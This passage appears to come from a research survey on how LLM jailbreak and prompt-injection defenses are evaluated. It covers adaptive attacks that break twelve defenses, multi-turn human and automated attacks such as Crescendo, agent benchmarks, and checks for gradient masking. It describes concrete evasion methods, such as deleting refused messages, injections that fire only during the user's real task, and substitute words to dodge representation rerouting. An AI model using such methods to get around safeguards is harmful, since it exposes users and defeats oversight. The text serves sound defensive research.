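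The table compares a fixed or weaker attack with the best automated adaptive attack. For the AgentDojo defenses other than MetaSecAlign, both figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For RPO, RR, StruQ and Data Sentinel, the weaker attack's figure comes from the paper's chart, which Willison (2025) transcribed in *New prompt injection papers*.

| Defense | How it works | Fixed or weaker attack | Adaptive attack | Method |
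|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | 28% | 99% | Search |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% | Search |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective instruction | 0% | 98% | Reinforcement learning |
| RR | Disrupts internal states for harmful content | 8% | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 62% | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
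| MetaSecAlign | Trains an agent's model against injections | 2% | 96% | Search |
| Protect AI | Detects injections with a classifier | 15% | 90% | Search |
| PromptGuard | Detects injections with a classifier | 26% | 94% | Search |
| PIGuard | Detects injections with a classifier | 0% | 71% | Search |
| Model Armor | Detects injections with Google's own filter | 28% | 90% | Search |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text makes a model forget a secret key | 0% | Over 80% | Reinforcement learning |
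| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | Search |

The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted. The chart shows 0% for the fixed attack against Model Armor, but the paper's detailed results show 28%.

Some of the low attack success rates have little to do with the defense. The fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense, so Spotlighting and PromptGuard barely reduced that rate. On GPT-5 Mini with no defense, the fixed attack never succeeded, but the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. A useless defense on that model would therefore appear to give perfect protection if it were tested only against the fixed attack.

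Fixed attacks don't use gradients, so gradient masking can't explain why they failed. They more likely failed because they involve no search and because the threat model excluded attackers who respond to the defense. Zhan and colleagues reached a similar result earlier in 2025 for eight defenses of AI agents.

Data Sentinel is different because its developers had also tested it with GCG and with adaptive attacks based on hand-written rules, and reported that it detected almost all of them. The reinforcement-learning attack on it also scored low at first, while the defense rejected simple proposals, but its scores rose sharply once a few attempts had partly succeeded. An evaluator who stopped early would have concluded that the defense was robust. The final attack redefined the assigned task so that the model performed the attacker's task instead.

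Most of the attack's success against MELON came from the search itself rather than from knowledge of the defense. MELON looks for actions that the agent takes even when its only task is to summarize the outside text, because such actions must come from that text. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search that used no knowledge of this method reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 76%. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, the search quickly found injections that took effect only during the user's real task, and the ASR rose to 95%.

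### The gradient attack on RPO

Nasr and colleagues distrust gradient attacks on text and prefer attacks that search over the text itself. However, GCG, a gradient attack, had a 96% success rate against the RPO defense, only two percentage points below the reinforcement learning attack.

The two findings are compatible because an unreliable attack can still succeed on a particular defense, and its success is just as conclusive as a better attack's. GCG's success also rules out severe gradient masking in RPO, which would have kept it from finding those jailbreaks. RPO adds fixed text to the prompt, which doesn't prevent an attacker from computing gradients through the model. The more likely weakness is that RPO's developers optimized the protective text against earlier attacks, while Nasr and colleagues optimized their attacks with that text in place.

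But RPO was the only defense on which they ran a gradient attack, so their experiments give little evidence on whether searching in text space works better than using gradients. The evidence for preferring text-space search comes mainly from earlier work, in which GCG was slow, needed careful tuning and often did worse than skilled human attackers. Running GCG on all twelve defenses would have shown where gradients still help and where a defense had made them useless.

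### Whether RR trains on attacks

Nasr and colleagues group RR with StruQ and MetaSecAlign as methods that train a model against existing attacks. They conclude that this training fails against new attacks for the same reason it failed in image classification, where training on a fixed set of weak attacks did not generalize.

This describes RR poorly, since its developers present it as independent of the attack because it trains on harmful answers. Overfitting to known attacks therefore can't fully explain its failure. The earlier experiments on RR point to a badly chosen objective, and the reinforcement-learning attack rewarded a harmful answer as well as a target text.

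The 100% success rate on RR matters because these jailbreaks are ordinary text, whereas the embedding attack had reached the same figure with vectors that no user could type. The result doesn't show which change mattered most, since the attack could rewrite the whole prompt, used a new objective and made many attempts. Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that the successful attacks did not exploit errors in the judge, which was part of the reward.

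R2D2 fits their account of training better than RR does. They say that, for images, only training that creates new attacks as it runs has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack it creates. R2D2 was trained this way with GCG attacks, and it resisted suffixes but not a prompt in another format.

### What the comparison leaves out

Nasr and colleagues chose their attacks separately for each defense and followed the original papers' tests where they could. Success means a harmful answer for RR, a particular phrase for StruQ and an unauthorized action for the agents. They acknowledge that the figures can't rank the defenses. Choosing a suitable attack is still a fair way to test whether each defense can be broken, because a real attacker would do the same.

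The selection of defenses is a stronger limitation. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any outside text, such as CaMeL. In most of their test cases, an injection can't change such a plan, so the attack would have failed. They argue that these systems suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. That criticism is reasonable, but because these systems were left out, the twelve failures don't show that every defense against prompt injection fails. The evidence on jailbreaks is also more limited than the paper's headline suggests, since only two of the twelve defenses address them. Nasr and colleagues did not test SmoothLLM or perplexity filters.

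The number of attempts can determine a result even when nothing else changes. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tests agents against a language model that adapts its approach to earlier replies. With the tasks, attackers and defenders held fixed, the attack success rate is only 0% to 1% when counting just the first turn, before the attacker can learn from a reply.

Comparing one fixed attempt with hundreds of adaptive ones may seem unfair to the defense, especially to anyone who agrees with Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues that making attacks take more effort has practical value. Nasr and colleagues chose not to study how hard each defense was to break, but their AgentDojo results include a partial measure of effort, the median number of queries before the first success.

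| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: ordinary tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: ASR | Gemini 2.5 Pro: median queries | GPT-5 Mini: ordinary tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: ASR | GPT-5 Mini: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% | 13 | 72% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 99% | 14 | 76% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 94% | 21 | 77% | 75% | 45 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 71% | 46 | 54% | 49% | 82 |
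| MELON | 58% | 89% | 20 | 66% | 71% | 110 |

These numbers weaken the objection that only an enormous budget could break the defenses. The search could use 800 queries per case but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200, far fewer than the number of candidates in a standard GCG run. Each query takes more computation, however, because one large model writes the candidate and another rates the result. The query counts also don't cover the reinforcement-learning attack, which requires training the attacking model.

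With PIGuard, successful attacks on Gemini took a median of 46 queries, about three and a half times as many as without it but still very few. The agent also completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The medians exclude searches that never succeeded, so they understate the added effort where a defense stopped more attacks.

The table also contradicts the paper's statement that prompting-based defenses add no robustness. Spotlighting lowered the ASR on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without reducing the model's usefulness. Although there were only 80 test cases and the search varied considerably between runs, chance alone is unlikely to explain a 28-point difference. Nasr and colleagues expect that more parallel runs would raise the ASR on GPT-5 Mini. If so, Spotlighting may only delay attacks on this model, and the experiment doesn't measure how long the delay would be.

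The search also missed some working attacks. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 cases that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could try each case and the search had one run. But their successes prove that the other 31% were breakable, so an evaluator who relied on the search alone would have overestimated robustness.

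### JBShield and its replacement

The 2026 re-evaluation of JBShield reports a successful attack on the defense and the effort needed to attack its replacement. JBShield uses a model's internal states to calculate one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak. It flags a prompt only when both scores are high, so an attacker needs to lower just one.

*Revisiting JBShield* attacks the JBShield detector with a modified GCG objective that lowers the harmful-content score and weakens the internal signal for refusal. Simpler changes to the objective did not evade the detector consistently. The final version had an average attack success rate of 46.2% across five configurations on Llama 3 8B, compared with the 0% originally reported. It also worked after the researchers recalibrated the detector with different numbers of examples. GCG's search had been adequate for many of these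 prompts, and the original attack failed largely because its objective didn't account properly for the detector.

The researchers then built a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures the refusal signal at several layers and token positions, giving 15 numbers for each prompt, and looks for patterns that resemble neither harmless nor openly harmful requests. On the attack that broke JBShield, RTV had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning it would rate a random attack as more suspicious than a random ordinary prompt about 99% of the time.

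A further attack, with full knowledge of RTV, reached an ASR of only 7% and took 13 times as much computation. The proposed explanation is that the attacker must suppress the refusal signal to jailbreak the model while keeping that signal looking normal to evade RTV. This attack provides better evidence than a test with fixed prompts, and it also measures the added computation, which Nasr and colleagues did not set out to do.

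The evidence for RTV is narrow. Its designers ran the adaptive attack themselves, and they acknowledge that attackers have beaten other detectors that look for unusual internal states. All their attacks swap tokens in a suffix, as GCG does, so the 7% figure may not hold for attackers who rewrite the whole prompt.

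## Multi-turn and human attacks

An evaluation may let an attacker rewrite the whole prompt but send only one message. Real users hold conversations, and several defenses that resisted single prompts have failed against people or programs that spread a jailbreak over several messages.

### What a conversation adds to the search

In a conversation, each reply depends on everything that came before it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the reply to message *q*ₜ as

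$$r_t=M(q_t\mid H_{t-1}),\qquad H_{t-1}=\{(q_1,r_1),\dots,(q_{t-1},r_{t-1})\}$$

where *M* is the model and *H* is the history of earlier messages and replies. A single-turn attack searches for one message with an empty history, while a multi-turn attack can also shape the history. The multi-turn attacker may still stop after one message, so the best multi-turn attack is at least as strong as the best single-turn attack.

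Multi-turn attacks use kinds of input that GCG and PAIR don't try. The number of possible inputs matters less, because a 20-token suffix alone has about 10⁹⁰ possibilities. GCG keeps the harmful request in the prompt word for word, so it never tries inputs that leave the request unstated. Its loss also covers only the immediate reply, so a harmless opening question would score badly even if it made a later message more likely to succeed. PAIR rewrites the request many times, but it sends each version as a separate prompt.

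Gradients are also hard to use across a whole conversation. The model's replies are discrete tokens, so an attacker can't backpropagate the final loss through them to the first message. Undefended models have the same problem, so this isn't gradient masking in the strict sense.

When a multi-turn attack breaks a defense that passed single-turn tests, it shows that the tests used too narrow a threat model. It doesn't by itself prove that the defense masked gradients. Human attackers don't use gradients, so masking them wouldn't affect the attackers' success.

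### Human red-teamers against four defenses

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B on 240 HarmBench requests. The defenses were representation rerouting (RR); Cygnet, which combines RR with other methods; latent adversarial training, which trains a model to resist harmful changes to its internal states; and DERTA, which trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer.

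One red-teamer had up to 30 minutes for each request. If the answer covered only part of the request, a second red-teamer started from scratch. A reviewer then checked every attempt marked as fully successful. If the reviewer rejected an attempt, a third red-teamer tried, and a second reviewer checked the result. Finally, OpenAI's GPT-4o had to classify the answer as harmful.

For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated single-turn attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, with HarmBench's default settings. They counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded.

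| Defense | ASR, human red-teamers | ASR, six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% (from its developers' paper) |

Li and colleagues did not run the automated attacks on Cygnet, which is closed-source. The 0% figure comes from its developers' results for AutoDAN, GCG and PAIR, which may have used a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). Li and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two Cygnet figures directly.

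Cygnet had a lower ASR than RR against automated attacks but a higher one against human red-teamers. The gap under red-teaming was almost 19 percentage points, which is large for 240 requests, though the red-teamers' skills may have varied between defenses.

About 92% of the successful jailbreaks used more than one turn. This doesn't show that the extra turns were necessary, because nobody asked the red-teamers to try with a single message. Someone whose first message fails will naturally continue in the same chat. Some common tactics, such as hiding the harmful words among harmless symbols, don't require a conversation.

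### What could inflate the gap

Li and colleagues caution against treating the table as a direct contest between people and programs. Several differences favored the red-teamers:

- They could send any number of messages within the time limit and choose among three temperatures, which control how randomly the model picks its words.
- Some requests got a second or third red-teamer. The effect was probably limited, since the rules provided extra attempts after a partial success or a rejected jailbreak but not after a plain failure. The combined automated score also gave each request six chances.
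- Human attacks cost orders of magnitude more than the automated ones. With equal spending, the programs could have run far longer searches.

Other differences worked against the red-teamers. They couldn't see the model's weights or token probabilities or write the beginning of its answer, whereas GCG had full access to the weights and gradients. The checks were also stricter for human attacks, because GPT-4o rejected about 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had already accepted. A real attacker could spend more than 30 minutes on the one request they cared about.

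The red-teamers could also adapt to each defense, while the automated attacks used default settings. Several noticed that particular words made the RR model produce gibberish, so they gave the model substitute terms. This agrees with Thompson and Sklar's observation that RR seemed to react to individual words.

Adaptation probably explains much of the gap between human and automated attacks on RR. Nasr and colleagues later reached a 100% attack success rate on RR by optimizing a prompt instead of a conversation, so the automated attacks' 8.3% greatly understated what single prompts could do. Part of the human advantage came from weak automated attacks, and the experiment can't separate that part from the effect of extra turns.

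The red-teamers also attacked a model that had gone through machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge instead of teaching the model to refuse. On 43 questions about biosecurity, they recovered answers to about 11 more questions than the six automated attacks combined, so at least some of the knowledge was still in the model. The red-teamers had no time limit per question here, so these results aren't comparable with those in the table.

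### Crescendo

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that a person or a program can carry out. The attack starts with a harmless question related to the attacker's goal. Each later message asks the model to expand or rework something it has just written, moving a little closer to the goal. The attacker may never have to state the full request.

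The automated version uses GPT-4 to write the messages, with up to ten rounds per conversation. If the target model refuses, the program deletes the refused message from the conversation and tries another, up to ten times, so the target model's context never contains its own refusals. The attack needs only the target model's finished replies.

In 2024, Russinovich and colleagues ran each attack ten times on each of 50 harmful requests. The first figure in each cell is the average success rate over all runs, and the second is the share of requests on which at least one run succeeded.

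| Attack | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 40.0% / 76% | 33.0% / 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% / 86% | 35.4% / 88% |
| Crescendo | 56.2% / 98% | 82.6% / 100% |

Many-shot jailbreaking puts many invented examples of compliance in one prompt. It succeeded at least once on most of the requests, so the models were far from safe against single prompts. Crescendo's main advantage was that it worked more consistently.

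In a small experiment on Llama 2 70B, Russinovich and colleagues showed how much the earlier messages contribute to compliance. They used a three-message conversation that led the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with a compliant word instead of the start of a refusal.

| Conversation | Estimated compliance with the last message |
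|---|---|
| All three messages | 99.9% |
| Without the first message | 17.3% |
| All three, but the last one names the word instead of referring back to it | Under 1% |

The last row suggests that Crescendo depends on keeping the harmful content out of the user's messages. However, the experiment covers only one mild example, and the first word of a reply is an imperfect measure of compliance. GCG's target-string objective also uses the start of a reply as a proxy for compliance.

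### Why Crescendo gets past RR

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran automated Crescendo attacks on Llama 3 8B with and without RR. RR lowered the overall ASR from 64.2% to 54.2%. In the original RR evaluation, which used only single-turn attacks, RR had lowered the average ASR to 3.8%.

The averages hide large differences between the ten requests. RR cut the ASR on one request from 55.6% to 7.1%, but on another the ASR rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. With at most 20 runs per request, the rise could easily be chance. Because the automated judge didn't always follow their definition of success, the researchers carried out five more attacks by hand and used those to study the model's internal states.

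For each of the five conversations, they kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model received. They used a small classifier to label the model's internal state at each token of the answer as harmful or benign. They had trained this classifier on RR's own harmful and harmless training texts, and it was more than 99% accurate on unseen single-turn examples.

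When the model received only the harmful request before the answer, the classifier labeled many of the answer's tokens as harmful. It labeled far fewer when the Crescendo conversation preceded the same answer. The share usually fell sharply when the researchers added one earlier exchange, and it tended to keep falling as they added more. The original Llama 3 showed the same trend.

This may explain why RR often fails to stop Crescendo. If a conversation keeps the model's internal states close to those for RR's harmless examples, RR may never disrupt them, even while the model writes a harmful answer.

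The explanation is plausible but unproven. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may detect some other difference between the training texts and the Crescendo conversations. All five conversations were successful attacks, so the study doesn't show whether the internal states look different when Crescendo fails. In any case, the finding concerns how RR generalizes and is not evidence that RR masks gradients.

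### Whether the turns themselves matter

Bullwinkel and colleagues also put each whole conversation, including the model's earlier replies, into a single user message. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. The context seems to matter more than who wrote it or how many messages it arrived in. The attacker first has to obtain or write the model's side of the conversation, so this isn't a practical attack on its own.

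*M2S* (2025) reports similar results from rewriting multi-turn jailbreaks as single prompts. The single prompts had a comparable ASR, and a higher one on many models. But they were based on existing jailbreak conversations, so the hard part of the search was already done.

*MultiBreak* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. For the same harmful goals, multi-turn conversations succeeded more often than single-turn prompts, and the ASR rose with the number of turns. But one generator produced all the single-turn prompts, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap. The comparison also grouped conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, which may have favored conversations that had already worked.

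The two results are compatible if conversation is mainly a good way to find jailbreaks. An attacker can use the model's reaction to each small step to choose the next one, then condense the result into one message. In such cases, a single-turn test that permitted any prompt would have allowed that message, and the attack failed because its search didn't find it. A narrow threat model and weak search can therefore both contribute to the same low score.

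### Budgets and judges in multi-turn tests

Evaluations of multi-turn attacks have their own problems. Zhang and colleagues compared five automated attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. They first ran each attack with its original settings and judge, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges and counted a success only if three judges agreed.

| Attack | GPT-5, original settings | GPT-5, strict settings | Llama 3 8B, original settings | Llama 3 8B, strict settings |
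|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 18.3% | 61.0% | 45.9% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 11.3% | 83.7% | 34.6% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 10.7% | 52.2% | 18.9% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 7.6% | 93.1% | 22.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 25.2% | 76.6% | 39.0% |

On GPT-5, Crescendo went from the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of the five attacks to the second highest. Much of the change came from requiring all three judges to agree. That requirement alone, with the same number of exchanges, lowered FITD's ASR on GPT-5 from 71.1% to 12.0%. The stricter figures may be too low, since one mistaken judge is enough to reject a real jailbreak, but the original figures for FITD and Chain of Attack are clearly unreliable.

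Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under strict settings, generate each message based on the previous reply. The other three use messages planned in advance. When Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's rules for revising and retrying them, the new attack beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. A defense that survives the older attacks may therefore fail against this combination.

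### Repeated attempts against AI agents

In the agent benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Jain and colleagues had language models attack other language models on 21 tasks, such as assessing a vendor or answering support tickets. An attack succeeded if the defender's output broke a rule of the task, for example by revealing a protected password. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a chatbot will answer harmful questions. The defenders had no working tools, so they could write forbidden output but not carry out forbidden actions.

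After the first round, the attack success rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and still rising. The ICML abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds.

The attacker remembers earlier rounds, but the defender starts each round as a new conversation. The increase therefore comes from repeated attempts and from what the attacker learns between them. On three tasks, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while attackers without that history succeeded in none of 36. Both had 15 attempts per run, so learning from the replies was evidently more important than the number of attempts.

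In another experiment, Jain and colleagues let the defender remember the earlier rounds too. The ASR fell from 57.4% to 31.5%, and to 14.8% when they also gave the attacker instructions suited to a continuing conversation. Memory helped the defender in this test, whereas a longer history helped the attacker in Crescendo, possibly because a defender with memory can recognize a series of suspicious attempts, while Crescendo deletes refused messages from the conversation. The experiment covered only three tasks and one attacking model, so the result may not hold more widely.

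Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks without letting the attacker adapt. The recorded messages worked again in 67.2% of trials on the model they had broken, but in only 11.8% on the other models. Fixed collections of conversations, such as the 537 jailbreaks that Li and colleagues released, may therefore make a new model look safer than it is. Russinovich and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2024, noting that each message in a multi-turn attack depends on the target model's previous reply.

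## Tests that tell masked robustness from real robustness

Most inflated scores came to light only after someone built a stronger attack. An evaluator can often notice the problem earlier, because a failing search tends to produce results that contradict each other. In their 2018 work on image classifiers, Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack that takes many steps.
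- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack that may change the picture without limit still fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds adversarial pictures where a gradient attack finds none.
- Allowing larger changes to the picture does not raise the success rate.

Most of these signs rest on the same reasoning. For example, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the best white-box attack must be at least as successful. If the white-box attack succeeds less often, its search has missed inputs that break the defense. Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not reveal every case of gradient masking.

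### A case from image classification

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a 2024 image defense, shows how such checks work. It makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds random noise, and has classifiers at several layers of the network score each possible label. A rule called CrossMax then combines the scores so that no single layer can dominate.

The defense looked strong at first. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 categories, the network classified 48% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks. Its developers also ran an attack that started from a blank picture and could change it without limit to get a label such as "cat". The attack produced catlike features, which suggested that the gradients were usable.

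Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss around an image in two directions, one toward an adversarial image and one random. The surface was full of spikes, so the gradient at any point was a poor guide to how the loss changed a short distance away. Using the same random choices on every run of the defense made the surface much smoother, but one large dip remained where a search could get stuck. Averaging the loss over many runs, as in expectation over transformation (EOT), stabilized the overall shape but left small spikes.

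Averaging repeated runs makes it easier to tell which change to the picture is better. Suppose one change is better than another by 0.1 in average loss, but the defense's randomness gives each measurement a standard deviation of 0.5. Comparing one run of each picks the better change only 56% of the time, while comparing averages of 100 runs of each picks it 92% of the time. In one of the attacks on this defense, more averaging helped up to about 100 runs per step and brought no consistent gain after that.

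Zhang and colleagues also tested the original attack on a problem known to have solutions. They retrained the network's last layer so that every picture had an adversarial version within the allowed distance. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the robustness claim.

Researchers tested whether CrossMax provided real protection by replacing it with a plain average, attacking the simplified network, and giving the resulting images to the real defense. Accuracy was about a third lower than when they attacked the defense directly. The defense had been vulnerable to such images all along, but CrossMax had hidden the gradients that led to them.

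The table shows the accuracy that remained on 100 test pictures. Each of the last three rows adds to the attack in the row above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Pictures made on the network without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

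The attack with no size limit had wrongly suggested that the gradients were unmasked. Gradients can be good enough to turn a blank picture into a cat and still be useless for finding the small changes that the threat model allows. Passing a test with unlimited changes is therefore weak evidence that gradients are unmasked.

The first version of this re-evaluation contained an error. Its attack ran in stages and measured the size limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original picture, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's developers, found the bug. For the corrected version, the researchers saved the finished pictures and used a separate program to test them against the original defense.

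### What "unbounded" means for a prompt

An unlimited attack on an image classifier should always succeed, because an attacker who may change every pixel can replace a dog with a cat. Text attacks are usually unlimited too, since researchers rarely restrict how far a jailbreak may depart from the original request, but they aren't guaranteed to succeed. Schwinn and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that even unconstrained attacks could not break language models without considerable manual effort. If such an attack fails, the evaluator doesn't know whether a working prompt exists.

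Allowing any prompt would also make some successes meaningless. A user could paste in a harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, and the harmful output would give the user nothing new. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when used as a judge, sometimes accepted answers that only repeated text from the prompt. An evaluator therefore has to decide which prompts count, and there is no agreed measure of distance between prompts to replace the limit on how much an attack may change an image.

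Embedding-space attacks are the closest equivalent to an unlimited image attack. Schwinn and Geisler's attack succeeded 100% of the time against representation rerouting (RR), so gradients could find harmful inputs to that model. But the image case is a reason for caution, since gradients that work for unrestricted vectors may still work poorly for choosing real tokens.

Schwinn and colleagues propose another test, in which developers train a model to withhold something harmless, such as a key, unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. As in Carlini and colleagues' test on GPT-2, the evaluator knows that a solution exists and needs no judge to recognize success. Even if the attack finds the trigger, a natural jailbreak may be harder to find.

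### The other signs applied to text

Comparing a one-step attack with a many-step attack is rarely useful for text, because one step of GCG changes a single token and seldom breaks a model.

Comparing the gradient attack with random search is more practical, but the comparison needs the undefended model as a baseline. Random search with a hand-written prompt did almost as well as GCG on undefended Llama 2 in 2024, so a near tie on a defended model would not suggest masking. Masking becomes more likely if the gradient attack beats random search on the undefended model but does worse than random search on the defended one.

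Random sampling can also beat a gradient attack simply because it gets more attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each without changing the wording. With a Qwen3 model as judge, 50% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. GCG succeeded on only 18% of the same requests, but the model answered each GCG suffix only once. The model had no added defense that could mask its gradients, so the gap is not evidence of masking.

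When more steps bring no gain, the attack may have found all it can, or its search may be stuck. The adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues usually leveled off early, but human attackers found working jailbreaks that it had missed. Plotting the loss and the attack success rate (ASR) together helps identify the cause. If the loss keeps falling while the ASR stays flat, the attack is probably optimizing a poor objective. If the loss also stops falling, weak search or masked gradients are more likely.

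Loss plots are harder to draw for text because there are no points between two tokens. An evaluator can plot the loss in embedding space, but GCG doesn't search that smooth surface. A more direct test would be to compare the change in loss that the gradient predicts with the actual change for a sample of token swaps. These predictions are often wrong even on undefended models, so the evaluator should look for a clear drop in their accuracy when the defense is added. For a defense that alters prompts at random, running the same prompt several times would also show how much of the variation in loss is noise.

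Software can automate some of these checks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) categorizes the ways gradient attacks fail and offers six indicators that detect the failures from the attack's optimization, along with a fix for each kind of failure. It tests the indicators on more than 15 models in three fields. The indicators would probably need adapting for attacks that swap tokens, since those attacks don't follow the gradient in small steps.

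### PAIR and GCG on representation rerouting

In Li and colleagues' 2024 tests on 240 requests, the black-box attack PAIR succeeded on more requests than the white-box attack GCG against two of the three defended Llama 3 models below.

| Defense | PAIR (black-box) | GCG (white-box) |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% (13 requests) | 2.9% (7 requests) |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% (14 requests) | 2.9% (7 requests) |
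| DERTA | 29.6% (71 requests) | 35.0% (84 requests) |

The RR result fits the warning sign, since an attacker with full access to the weights did worse than one who saw only the answers. However, chance could explain a difference of six requests. The 95% confidence intervals are about 3% to 9% for PAIR and 1% to 6% for GCG. Because both attacks faced the same requests, a more sensitive paired test is possible, but it would reach the usual 5% significance level only if PAIR had also broken all seven requests that GCG broke. GCG also did better on RR than the other three black-box attacks, whose success rates were 0.4% to 1.7%.

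A deeper problem with the comparison is that PAIR and GCG search different sets of prompts. A white-box attacker could in principle rewrite the whole request, as PAIR does, but GCG only adds a suffix, so PAIR outperforming GCG doesn't prove that GCG's gradients were bad.

The original RR evaluation, also from 2024, is a better comparison because it included Llama 3 without RR. GCG's success rate was more than twice PAIR's without RR but only a third of PAIR's with it. Since RR affected GCG much more than PAIR, the general difficulty of searching over text can't be the only reason GCG failed on RR.

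Either masked gradients or a badly chosen objective could have this effect, but the objective is the better explanation because GCG worked much better against RR with a loss based on sampled answers. The GCG test was unreliable, as the warning sign suggested, but the sign wasn't enough to identify the cause.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found further evidence against using the target phrase. They gave models a harmless request for a blog post about software and measured how improbable the usual compliant opening was. Several safety-trained models, including one with RR, had an extremely high loss on this opening. Beyer and colleagues think the models had probably seen similar openings in their safety training. This check takes very little computation and can reveal an unsuitable target before an evaluation.

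### Small samples and single answers

Small test sets can make a defense look more or less robust than it is, even when the attack works as intended. Beyer and colleagues note that most jailbreak benchmarks contain 100 to 500 harmful requests and that researchers often use only 40 to 100 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its attack success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. This interval accounts only for random sampling of the requests, not for judge errors or differences between the benchmark's requests and those of real users.

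Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small sets let researchers with limited computing power test ideas quickly. Fifty requests are plenty when an attack raises the ASR from near zero to near 100%, but small sets are much less suitable for ranking two defenses that differ by a few points.

Many evaluations also judge a single answer generated without random sampling, although chat services usually sample. In the repeated-sampling experiment on Llama 2, the Qwen3 judge found no harmful answers when the model answered each of the 50 requests once, but found harmful answers to half of them after 100 tries.

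The number of answers each attack can collect can even reverse which one ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewords the request with DeepInception, which places the request inside a layered science-fiction story. On Vicuna, rewording led by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 answers per request and DeepInception got one. It trailed by 50 points when both could collect at most five. Rewording also ran one search instead of five in the second test, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

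### Errors in the attack software

A small programming error can make a model look more robust than it is. Llama 2 begins each answer with a whitespace token, which a developer has to add to the target phrase by hand. The token is invisible, so its omission doesn't show in the text. When Beyer and colleagues included it, GCG reached an attack success rate of 91% after 250 steps. Without it, GCG reached only 63%, because the search had to force the model to skip a token that it almost always produces.

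Reasonable implementation choices can change the measured attack success rate (ASR) almost as much as mistakes can. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, GCG's ASR ranged from 71% to 85% depending on the chat template, the permitted tokens and the precision of the model's weights. Leaving out the system prompt lowered it to 47%. If developers test a defense and its baseline with different settings, a ten-point drop in ASR may therefore come entirely from the settings.

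Other errors make attacks look too strong. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used GCG software often lets through control tokens, which users can't enter, or token sequences that no typed text would produce. They recommend storing every candidate prompt as a string that a user could submit. Saving the finished images and testing them separately serves the same purpose for image attacks.

### Judges that create or hide differences

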